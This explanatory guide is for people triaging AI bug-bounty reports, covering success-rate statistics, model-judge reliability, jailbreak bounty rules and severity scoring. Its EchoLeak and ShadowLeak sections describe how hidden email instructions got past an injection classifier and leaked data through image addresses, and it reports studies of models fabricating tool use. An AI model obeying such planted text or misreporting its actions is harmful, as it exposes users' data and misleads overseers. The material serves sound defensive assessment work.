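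Statisticians who work on surveys have a standard correction for this. If the triager makes $n$ runs in total, with $m$ runs in each account, they carry about as much information as this number of independent runs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

$\rho$ measures how alike the runs within an account are. It is zero if the account makes no difference and one if all the runs in an account always agree. Fifty runs spread over five accounts are equivalent to about 18 independent runs if $\rho$ is 0.2, and to five if $\rho$ is one.

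A triager will rarely know $\rho$, but can see the problem by listing the results for each account. If five accounts succeed in 6, 4, 5, 5 and 6 of their ten runs, the variation looks like ordinary chance. Results of 10, 10, 0, 0 and 6 almost certainly reflect real differences between the accounts, which the 52% average would hide.

A temporary filter setting or a faulty search result can affect all the runs done on the same day. Even an attack that succeeds 100 times on one model version may fail after the next update. If an update arrives during the test, the triager should count the runs on each version separately, because the combined rate may not describe either one.

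Success rates also depend on the surface tested, and adding runs on one surface won't reveal the rate on another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, whereas attacks through the graphical interface reached a 57.1% success rate within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on.

A triager with time for 20 runs will usually learn more from four runs in each of five clean accounts, spread over two or three days, than from 20 in a row in one account. If the report concerns one unusual configuration, the triager should instead hold that configuration fixed and accept that the result applies only to it.

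### Stopping at the first success

Many people test an attack until it works and then stop. This is a sensible way to find a flaw, but it exaggerates the success rate. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has a 51% chance of working at least once in the first two runs. A researcher who stops at that first success will report a rate of 100% or 50%, and both meet OpenAI's threshold.

The average size of the error is easy to calculate. If a researcher stops at the first success and divides one by the number of runs, the expected result is

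$$\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}$$

If a researcher stops testing at the first success, the reported success rate will be too high on average, even if they count every run honestly. An attack that works 10% of the time will have an average reported rate of 26%, and one that works 30% of the time will have an average of 52%. The bias arises because the count always ends on a success.

Triagers can fix this by treating the first success as the discovery, then starting a new count with a fixed number of runs. They can still end a "5 of 10" test early, after five successes or six failures, because the remaining runs can't change the decision. But they shouldn't record the success rate at that point as an estimate.

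Choosing the best of many prompts causes a similar error. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of an attack, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tries each version ten times. The chance that at least one version succeeds five or more times is about 96%. If the researcher reports only that version and its ten runs, the triager will probably get a lower rate and may suspect a false claim. The researcher can get a fairer estimate by running the chosen version again and counting only the new runs.

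### The OLMo bounty of 2024

In August 2024, 495 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, took part in an early AI bounty to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the event's software logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't mislead the judges by submitting only the outputs that failed.

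The judges wanted evidence of a systematic flaw, meaning behaviour that contradicted the claims in the model's documentation. They compared a report to a scientific argument and its assessment to a small peer review. Participants submitted 200 reports over two days, so the judges made quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown one example of a kind of failure the judges already knew about.

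At first, many participants submitted single prompts that got past the model's safeguards, as they would in an ordinary bug bounty. McGregor and colleagues explain that such a prompt may point to a wider problem or may just be a product of random sampling. During the first day, the judges began offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a more systematic demonstration. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying for single prompts.

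One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated when the judges at first refused to accept single prompts. He benefited from the $50 level, but he relied heavily on jailbreaks and was frustrated again when the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks. After several conversations with them, he learned to show that a method worked more generally, and he earned $2,350 of the $7,400 the event paid out. The organisers think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that vendors aim for systematic flaws but keep a limited reward for single examples.

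The judges set no minimum number of runs or success rate. Their idea of a systematic flaw also differs from OpenAI's rule, which concerns how often a behaviour recurs. One prompt could work every time and still be an isolated flaw that engineers can block with a small change. A method that works on 20% of a hundred different requests would fail a 50% test, but it may reveal a deeper weakness. A good report of a jailbreak method would state both how often one prompt works when repeated and how many different requests the method works on.

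Reviewers also need an expected failure rate to compare a count with. McGregor and colleagues ask whether a harmful error is the expected result of a system's known failure rate or a sign of a deeper problem. If a vendor's documentation said that a filter misses 10% of harmful requests, 10 misses in 100 comparable requests would be unsurprising, but 30 would be surprising because the Wilson interval for that result starts at 22%.

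The event also shows that many runs don't guarantee a representative result. While processing reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter, WildGuard, in a more permissive way than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the software asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier for every participant, and the same setting would have affected any further runs on that system.

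Even with complete logs, the judges found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. Participants couldn't label each output in the software, for example as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in the report text. Automated scoring confused people more than it helped. McGregor and colleagues consider human labelling the most powerful improvement they could make. Without it, the number of runs is in the log, but someone else has to work out how many succeeded.

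## Deciding whether the output proves the claim

A triager can get the same output in every run and still have no evidence that the reported effect took place. A model can write "I have sent the email" whether or not an email went out, because it generates text by picking likely tokens. If the claimed effect is outside the conversation, the triager has to look for it there.

### Effects the model only described

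Suppose a researcher pastes a short program into a chatbot, asks the model to run it and receives what looks like a list of files on the vendor's server. The researcher reports remote code execution, one of the most serious flaws in ordinary software, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. But the model may have invented a plausible list. Microsoft says that reports in which the model "pretends to run arbitrary code provided to it" typically earn no Copilot bounty.

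To test the claim, the triager can change the program so that nobody could realistically guess its result. For example, the program could compute a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of a new random string and send the hash to a test server. If the right value arrives, some computer ran the program. If the product blocks network access, the triager can compare the hash in the reply with one computed separately. Real execution may still be harmless, because many assistants deliberately run users' code in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The researcher then has to show that the code reached something outside the sandbox, such as a file the vendor planted there for the test.

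Models also describe tool actions that never took place. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models gave wrong answers, and found fabricated tool use in zero to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. The software running the models contributed to this. In 462 of the 469 runs where a proprietary model fabricated tool use and no tool was called, the model had written its tool request and its final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run before calling the tool. The rates therefore apply to the models in that software, and could be higher or lower in a commercial product.

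A tool can also run and return nothing useful. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this on 1,024 items and found that 14.1% of responses were dishonest, meaning the model either stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support or declined with an invented excuse. If an assistant appears to reveal a colleague's salary, the triager should check whether the lookup returned that figure.

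A good log makes this check easy. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) counted an attack that deletes files as successful only if the model's response contained a structured tool call, not if its text mentioned deletion. But a tool call is only a request, which the software may refuse. The best evidence is the result of the action, such as the message in the recipient's inbox. A missing log entry doesn't always prove that the attack failed. Data can leak when the user's browser loads an image from a web address that contains the data. The assistant's tool log may not record that request, but it would still show up at the receiving server.

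A supposed system prompt is harder to check from outside. According to *AISPA* (2026), people who maintain public collections of system prompts repeat the extraction in separate chats and check that the text fits the product. This rules out many invented prompts, but a model could invent similar generic instructions each time. Genuine copies can also differ. One collection's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt had 102,000 characters, while another's had 237,000 because it included the tool definitions.

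A published original gives a better comparison. *Just Ask* (2026) measured a semantic similarity of 0.89 between an extracted prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast and the one that its developer, xAI, had released. That score reflects meaning more than exact wording, so a triager should also look for details that nobody would guess. A vendor's own triagers can compare the text with the prompt in use at the time.

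A chatbot can invent convincing private data, such as a realistic street and postcode when asked for another customer's address. To check whether a leak is real, the triager can plant a random value in one test account and run the attack from another. Eight random letters have about 209 billion combinations, so if the attack returns that value, the leak is almost certainly real. The value must not appear in the prompt, the attacker's account or any page that the chatbot can search. The triager should also use a new value for each run, in case the chatbot's memory carries over the old one.

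A triager can't check a claim of extracted training data by planting a value, because the model has already been trained. Instead, the triager has to compare the output with the real record. Microsoft accepts these claims only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy". A researcher who extracts a hundred phone numbers, one of them genuine, hasn't met that standard unless an attacker could tell which one it is.

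| Claim | What may have happened instead | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| The model ran code on the server | It guessed what the program would print | A computed random value reaches a test server |
| The assistant sent or deleted something | It never called the tool, or the call failed | Tool logs and the state of the mailbox or files |
| The model revealed its system prompt | It wrote plausible instructions | Comparison with the real prompt |
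| The model leaked another user's data | It invented the data or found it on a public page | A planted value comes back from a second account |
| The model revealed training data | It wrote a realistic record | Comparison with the original record |

### When the text is the harm

These checks don't help with jailbreaks, because the reported effect is the forbidden text itself. The triager has to decide whether the model complied with the request and, for technical subjects, whether its answer would work.

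Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to keep a cake recipe secret. After a jailbreak, the chatbot might produce a bread recipe, a cake recipe without quantities, or a complete recipe with the wrong oven temperature. Somebody who has never baked could easily accept the last one as correct. Similarly, *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) separates relevant but wrong or unworkable answers to dangerous requests from successful ones.

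Researchers disagree about how much a jailbreak reduces answer quality. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on mathematics fell by up to 92%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for advanced models. That study used multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks, and picking the right option is easier than writing a complete procedure. A triager can't safely assume that a jailbroken answer is right or that it is useless.

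Subject specialists are the obvious graders, but they are scarce and sometimes disagree. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes graders' qualifications among the details to report because people without enough expertise may be unsuitable. In one of its examples, two people with microbiology PhDs wrote the grading rubric and two others checked it. The team threw out five questions on which the experts disagreed.

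A rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain, makes grading quicker and more consistent. However, graders who follow one can give credit to an answer that mentions the right items but combines them wrongly, and can miss a correct answer that uses a method the rubric doesn't list. Many teams now use a model judge, a language model that reads the request and the reply and gives a verdict. It is cheaper than a specialist and can grade thousands of replies, but it also makes mistakes.

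### How often model judges are wrong

Wu and colleagues measured how often judges accept answers that only look harmful. They took 154 replies from an earlier experiment in which models had deliberately given wrong answers to harmful requests instead of refusing. They graded the replies with five existing methods and their own method, SEAV, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. For comparison, they used the same methods on 262 replies that people had labelled as jailbroken or not.

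StrongREJECT is a published grading rubric. JADES splits each request into smaller questions. SEAV splits the reply into steps, checks each step against web sources, and then checks the order of the steps.

| Grading method | Deliberately wrong replies accepted as jailbreaks | Accuracy on human-labelled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model alone | 57.8% | 87.0% |
| Judge model with web search | 57.1% | 86.3% |
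| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 92.0% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 84.0% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 91.6% |

The StrongREJECT judge agreed best with the human labels but was the worst at rejecting wrong answers. A vendor that chose a judge by its agreement with ordinary human labels could therefore pay bounties for wrong answers. The percentages for the wrong replies are approximate, because nobody independently checked that each one was wrong. The human-labelled set also left out replies marked as partial successes, which are probably the hardest to grade.

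SEAV costs about $200 for 1,000 replies, which is little compared with a bounty. But web sources can't confirm dangerous facts that nobody has published, and those matter most to bounty programs. Wu and colleagues also found that SEAV passed some vague instructions that left out the specifics a person would need.

A judge can also react to the tone of a reply. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed text before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, without changing the replies themselves. Eight judges graded both versions. One kind of added text changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

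Running the GPT-4o-mini judge three times and taking the majority verdict reduced the figure only to 18.2%. Giving the same model a stricter rubric, with instructions to ignore tone and grade the usable content, reduced it to 1.7%. A triager who suspects this kind of error should change the grading instructions before adding more runs.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic result. People graded 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. Judges often agreed on the wrong answer, so a panel of judges wouldn't reliably fix the problem.

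This sample was harder to grade than ordinary model output because one judge had already accepted every item. Bounty reports are selected in a similar way, since researchers submit the outputs that look most successful. The people grading the outputs assessed whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work. The 22% figure would probably have been lower if they had also rejected incorrect instructions.

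### 0DIN's scoring system

0DIN publishes its method for grading jailbreaks, which few programs do. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* has five standard tests: two on illegal drugs, one on a chemical weapon, one on a biological weapon and one on reproducing a copyrighted novel. 0DIN accepts an output as a bounty submission only if it scores at least 80% on the copyright test or 70% on one of the others. The jailbreak must also affect at least one model outside the Grok, Mistral and Command R families, which 0DIN considers too prone to breaking content rules.

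The copyright test measures how many short sequences of words match the original text. It is the easiest to trust because the grader has that text. In the other tests, software checks for expected components and conditions, then gives a score out of 100. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026), a post on 0DIN's blog, explains that the scoring distinguishes an output that names an ingredient from one that gives a procedure. The software may still accept an answer that combines all the expected elements in an unworkable way. An older version of 0DIN's documentation described its drug test as "non-perfect" but a good basis for ranking techniques.

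0DIN combines the quality of the output with the breadth of the jailbreak in a score from 0 to 10:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

$BV$ is the share of tested vendors affected, and $BM$ is the share of tested models. $RT$ is the share of subjects on which the technique works, and $FD$ is the average quality of the outputs, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80%. The terms are 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, which give a score of 6.95.

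The combined score is useful for ranking jailbreaks but can't replace a check of the output. A jailbreak that got a perfect answer from one of 15 models, and so affected one of six vendors, would score only about 3.5 if it worked on just one subject. One that worked everywhere but produced answers of 30% quality would score 7.9. 0DIN's separate pass marks prevent the second jailbreak from qualifying on breadth alone. Thal says 0DIN uses JEF to triage hundreds of submissions a month, but he doesn't report how often its scores agree with those of specialists.

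### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has used a fixed set of questions since its first biology contest. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced in July, asked for one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) followed in August and added the condition that the prompt must not trigger moderation. Both contests offered $25,000 to the first person or team to clear all ten questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several.

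OpenAI opened the GPT-5.5 round in April 2026 with only five questions and no advertised reward for using several prompts. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a permanent private program with higher rewards.

| Round | Product | Questions | Moderation rule | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | None stated | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | Must not trigger it | $25,000 |
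| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex desktop | 5 | Must not trigger it | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| From July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Number not announced | None announced | $50,000 |

These conditions make most of the verification simple. OpenAI can read the conversation to check that it began from a clean chat and that the participant used the same prompt for every question. It should also be able to tell from its logs whether a filter intervened. A prompt that gets an answer but triggers moderation fails, so the contest tests the product's defences as a whole and not only whether the model refuses.

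"Successfully answer" is harder to verify, and OpenAI hasn't published who grades the answers, how accurate they must be or whether a participant can retry a question. Retries could greatly affect the result. If a prompt had an independent 90% chance of getting a good answer to each question, it would get good answers to all five on the first attempt 59% of the time, and to all ten 35% of the time.

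A fixed question set makes grading easier because specialists can prepare the correct answers in advance. A triager can then compare a reply with an approved answer instead of researching an unfamiliar procedure. However, a prompt tuned to five known questions may fail on a sixth, so success on the whole set is good but incomplete evidence that a jailbreak is universal.

OpenAI announced no winners or success counts when it made the program permanent, and its non-disclosure agreement prevents participants from publishing their findings. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone won either, because OpenAI may have raised it after nobody won or to attract more participants after someone did.

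### Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably gets forbidden answers across a wide range of prompts. This definition seems to allow a method that the researcher adapts to each question, whereas OpenAI's contests call for one prompt. Anthropic also requires the jailbreak to get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, and it shares those questions only with accepted participants.

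Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, with larger rewards for more detailed and accurate answers. This sliding scale uses more of the evidence than a single pass mark would, but it also makes the reward depend on Anthropic's grading. The company keeps its rubric private, so a researcher who receives a low award can't easily tell which answers lowered it.

Anthropic's earlier contests had a stricter test. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes one in which 183 active participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype of the filters named in the title. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

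A public challenge followed from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part in over 300,000 chats, and that four teams shared $55,000 for "universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks". These results show that researchers could get past the filters in that version, but not how many of the four teams found a fully universal jailbreak.

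### Microsoft's contextual factors

Most reports of harmful content are made outside contests that use prepared questions. When assessing these reports, Microsoft considers the depth of the response, the availability of the information and the nature of the user's interaction. It doesn't explain how it weighs these factors, but each addresses a different reason why an alarming output may matter less than it seems.

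A usable answer has more detail than a general description. Telling someone that locks have pins, for example, doesn't teach them to open one. A triager can often spot a vague answer, but a long answer full of numbers may look useful when it isn't.

Availability is about what the model adds to what a person could already find. Microsoft's "malicious uses" category, for example, covers content that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to do harm, particularly if it brings together information that isn't widely available. A triager can search for the claims in an answer, but failing to find them is weak evidence that the model added anything useful, because a false procedure that the model invented won't appear in a search either and could pass the same test.

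The interaction shows how the user got the output. If a user asks for train times and receives a racial slur, the product has failed in ordinary use. If the user spent an hour persuading it to write the slur, the report mainly shows that a determined person can make it display offensive text on their own screen. This distinction matters less for dangerous technical information, because determined people are the ones the vendor is worried about.

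### When the triager needs a specialist

A triager can usually test a claimed data leak safely using two accounts, but can't test instructions for a weapon by following them. The triager would have to recognise a wrong quantity or a missing step from knowledge that security training doesn't provide. Asking an outside search engine or model to check the text could spread the dangerous details.

A sensible program would let the triager establish which model produced the text, from what starting state and whether it refused any part, since none of this needs a specialist. The triager could then send the text through a restricted channel to a specialist qualified to assess it, and record its accuracy as unverified until the specialist replies. The vendor can sometimes act before then. Wu and colleagues point out that a model should refuse altogether on some subjects, such as making biological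 weapons, so even a wrong answer shows that its safeguards failed.

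## Testing what an attack needs and setting its severity

After confirming an effect, the triager has to find out what an attacker needs to cause it. An assistant that leaks email only after its user ignores a warning and clicks twice puts far fewer people at risk than one that leaks email whenever a stranger sends the user a message. Testing these preconditions can show that an attack is more or less serious than the researcher reported.

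### Changing one precondition at a time

The triager changes one factor at a time, as with a failed replay, but starts from a setup in which the attack works. In the leaked subject lines example, the researcher may have asked the assistant to summarise the hostile email by name. The triager could ask "What's new today?" instead. If the assistant still leaks the subject lines, the attack works even when the victim doesn't ask about that email, which makes it more serious than the report claimed.

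| Question | A test that changes one thing | Result that points to higher severity |
|---|---|---|
| Who can plant the content? | Send the email from an outside address instead of a colleague's | A stranger's email works |
| What must the victim do? | Ask an ordinary question instead of one about the hostile email | The victim only has to use the product normally |
| Which settings and permissions does the attack need? | Return each setting to its default, then remove permissions one by one | The default settings are enough |
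| Does a confirmation prompt appear? | Decline the prompt | The data leaves anyway |
| What data can leave, and by what route? | Plant marked values in the mailbox, files and chat history, then block one route at a time | The attacker can reach several sources |
| Does the effect last? | Delete the email and start a new conversation | The assistant still obeys |
| Does it reach other users? | Ask from a second account that shares files with the first | The second account leaks too |

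A difference between small counts may be due to chance. Suppose the attack works in eight of ten runs with memory switched on and three of ten with it off. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two counts, gives about a 7% chance of a gap at least this wide if memory made no difference. If the attack instead worked in 16 of 20 runs with memory on and six of 20 with it off, that chance would be about 0.4%.

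Testing every combination of seven preconditions with two settings each would take 1,280 runs, at ten runs for each of the 128 combinations. Testing a baseline and then changing one precondition at a time takes only 80. But changing one at a time can miss preconditions that substitute for each other. If data can leave through either a link or an image, the attack still works when only one is blocked, so a triager who tests them separately may decide that neither matters. The logs should show which route the data took in each run.

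The route also determines where the triager should look. In the *ShadowLeak* attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, a hidden instruction in an email made the agent send inbox data to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never show up in the victim's browser or in the monitoring on an employer's computers. A triager who watched only the test computer could wrongly conclude that no data had been sent.

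The triager should record whether a confirmation prompt appeared and how it was worded. A prompt that reads "Allow the assistant to continue?" gives a user much less chance of spotting an attack than one that displays the recipient and the full message. If the product has an "always allow" option, the triager should repeat the test with it turned on, since many users will have chosen it.

### EchoLeak, precondition by precondition

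EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a worker's email, files and chats to answer questions. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) gives the researchers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attacker's position in more detail in *EchoLeak*.

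Anyone who could email the victim could plant the content. Ravia says the sender's address didn't matter, and the attacker needed no account in the victim's organisation and no access to Copilot. The email still had to get past a Microsoft classifier that looks for prompt injections. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the human reader.

The victim had to use Copilot but didn't have to open the email or click anything, which is why Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click". Reddy and Gujral assume an employee who at least occasionally asks Copilot something during normal work. Copilot's search then had to retrieve the hostile email, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that touched on many workplace subjects and would come up for many different questions. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but gives no retrieval rate. A triager would want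 one, because an email retrieved for one question in a thousand is a much smaller threat than one retrieved for half of them.

**Settings and permissions.** According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, the attack worked with the default configuration. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented it. The attack needed only Copilot's normal access, which covers whatever the victim can read.

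The victim was never asked to confirm the leak. Asking for confirmation before each tool call probably wouldn't have prevented it, because Copilot didn't call a tool to send the data. It wrote a reply containing an image, which the victim's browser loaded automatically.

The attack could steal anything in Copilot's context: the conversation so far, files and messages it had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and organisation. The stolen text was sent as part of an image's web address. Copilot's page allowed images only from a list of approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list and would fetch outside addresses.

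In a blog post, Willison names three conditions that together make this kind of data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the leak, so they are good preconditions to test first. The ability to send data out is often the easiest for engineers to remove.

The attack didn't need to change Copilot's memory to last, because the email stayed in the mailbox and could presumably take effect again whenever a search found it. The email also included an instruction telling Copilot not to mention it as a source, and a victim who saw only a broken image had little reason to look for it.

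**Whether it reached other users.** Each email affected the person who received it, and the attacker could email any number of people. The CVE record, as republished by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), includes a CISA assessment that marks the attack as automatable and its technical impact as total. The record lists no known exploitation.

### Microsoft's severity tables

Microsoft rates prompt injection mainly by whether the victim has to do anything for the attack to work. An attack that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf is Critical if it needs no user interaction, and Important if it needs some, such as one or more clicks.

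The EchoLeak researchers went through three versions of the attack. The table applies Microsoft's published rule to each version, and the resulting ratings differ. Microsoft itself published a rating only for the flaw as a whole.

| Route out | What the victim had to do besides use Copilot | Rating under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A link in Copilot's reply | Click the link | Important |
| An image loaded through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service | Be signed in and accept an invitation to the attacker's site | Important |
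| An image loaded through Teams | Nothing | Critical |

A researcher who stopped at the first version would have reported an Important flaw, though the hidden instructions and the data at risk were much the same in all three versions. A triager should therefore spend some time checking whether another route removes the need for a click before settling on the lower rating.

The rule also depends on what counts as interaction. EchoLeak's victim had to ask Copilot a question, yet Microsoft recorded the attack as needing no user interaction. Microsoft evidently doesn't count ordinary use of the product. That is reasonable for a tool people use all day, but the decision is harder for a feature that most people open once a month.

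The prompt injection table doesn't distinguish between types of stolen data, so leaks of subject lines and passwords fall in the same row. Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, so a low success rate could lower a rating, but Microsoft doesn't publish how much weight it gives the success rate.

A report rated below Important can still earn money. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* introduced rewards of up to $5,000 for moderate flaws. Microsoft normally closes moderate cases without sending them to engineers, so a researcher could be paid for a flaw that nobody plans to fix soon.

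Microsoft rates a second group of attacks, called inference attacks, by how sensitive the data is. In an inference attack, someone works out hidden information by querying the model through its normal interface.

| What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
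| A sensitive property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A missing detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| The model's design or weights | Critical | Important | Low |

Microsoft gives no numerical threshold for how confident an attacker must be for this table to apply. Suppose an attack tests whether a patient's record was in a training set. It flags 90% of the patients whose records were in the set and wrongly flags 10% of those whose records weren't. If one candidate in 100 had a record in the set, then among 10,000 candidates the attack flags 90 correctly and 990 wrongly, so a flagged patient's record has only about an 8% chance of having been in the set. Reporting only the 90% figure would make the attack seem much more reliable than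 it is.

The choice between the two tables can change the rating even when the victim's loss is identical. If a crafted question makes a model reveal another user's confidential message, the vulnerability is rated Important under the inference table. If hidden instructions make an assistant send the same message to an attacker without the victim clicking anything, it is rated Critical under the injection table. Microsoft may consider the second attack worse because the attacker can choose the victim, though it doesn't say so.

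These tables also change. Microsoft listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability in 2023 but doesn't count it as one in its current table. A triager should note which edition a rating comes from.

### Google's reward grid

Google's AI bounty sets rewards by the category of attack and the tier of product. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists eight categories, labelled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The most serious, S1, covers attacks that change a victim's account or data and has the top rewards of $20,000 and $15,000 mentioned earlier. Reports of sensitive data theft, the next category, earn up to $15,000 for both flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 for the lowest tier, according to SecurityWeek. Reports of model theft and of attacks that help with phishing earn up to $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With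 Payouts Up To $30,000*. The $30,000 in that title includes bonuses for exceptional reports.

Microsoft puts stealing data and taking actions in the same row and rates both by the clicks an attack needs. Google rates attacks by their effect and, at least in flagship products, pays more for changing a victim's account than for stealing a file. Clicks aren't one of the two axes in Google's grid, but its panel may well consider them when deciding how much of the maximum to pay.

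Microsoft and Google differ most over model theft. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model Critical, while Google pays at most a quarter of its top reward for it. Perhaps Google cares more about harm to users than to itself, or expects outsiders to recover only small parts of a model. Either way, a reward is what a company will pay for a report, and a triager shouldn't treat it as a measure of danger.

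For the email attack, the product matters more in the grid than in Microsoft's table. The same change to a victim's calendar can earn the researcher more if the attack works through Gemini than through a standard product. Paying by product reflects the number of people at risk fairly well, but it doesn't account for how hard the attack is to carry out.

### How CVSS scores an attack

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit FIRST owns, to score flaws in all kinds of software on a scale from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 4.0 to 6.9 Medium.

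The EchoLeak record uses version 3.1, which first calculates how easy the attack is:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$AV$ is the attack vector, worth 0.85 if the attacker can work over the internet. $AC$ is attack complexity, worth 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high. $PR$ is the privileges the attacker needs, worth 0.85 for none. $UI$ is user interaction, worth 0.85 for none and 0.62 if the victim must do something. EchoLeak gets the value for the easiest attack on all four, which gives 3.9.

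CVSS then adds a number for the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can alter data) and availability. The total rises if the damage spreads from the faulty component to another with its own security controls. CVSS calls this a change of "scope", which is unrelated to the scope of a bounty program.

GCVE records two scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Microsoft and NVD agreed on everything about how the attack works and on the high loss of confidentiality, but only Microsoft recorded a change of scope and a low loss of integrity. The table shows how each score would change if one precondition were stricter.

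| Version of EchoLeak | Microsoft's other values | NVD's other values |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |
| The victim must do something | 8.2 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |
| High attack complexity | 7.5 (High) | 5.9 (Medium) |

Requiring a click lowers the score by about one point here, and in Microsoft's own table it separates Important from Critical. The choice between the two sets of values changes the score by more than that.

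A company's severity label can also differ from its CVSS rating for the same vulnerability. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) describes another information leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft labels the leak Critical, but its CVSS score is 7.5, or High. Its CVSS values for attack and damage are the same as those NVD gave EchoLeak. If a report says only "critical", readers can't tell which scale it uses.

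Requiring a particular setting often lowers an attack's CVSS score less than a triager might expect. The *User Guide* to version 3.1 says to assume that the target has whatever configuration the attack needs, as long as that configuration is reasonable. Turning off security features, or using a setting the vendor says never to use, isn't reasonable. If the email attack works only when an administrator has allowed web access, a scorer would therefore assume that web access is on. The score then reflects the severity for exposed customers, regardless of how many there are.

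### Why the success rate has no field

Version 4.0 of CVSS splits some of these choices more finely. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists five metrics for how an attack works, none of which is a percentage: attack vector, attack complexity, attack requirements, privileges required and user interaction.

The CVSS v4.0 metric closest to measuring an attack's success rate is attack requirements, which can only be "none" or "present". Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* explains that the metric covers conditions that hinder an attack but weren't put there as defences, including cases where the attacker has to launch the attack several times. This was probably meant for timing bugs, but a model's random choice of tokens is arguably similar. Even if a triager selects "present", though, an attack that works 5% of the time gets the same value as one that works 60% of the time.

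CVSS deliberately leaves likelihood mostly out of its scores. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score uses the worst case for anything that depends on current threats or a particular customer's systems, and users can adjust it when they know more. Supplemental metrics add information but never change the score. This approach suits easily repeated attacks better than a single attempt on one person. A triager should write the success rate and the number of runs next to the score, because readers can't work them out from the score alone.

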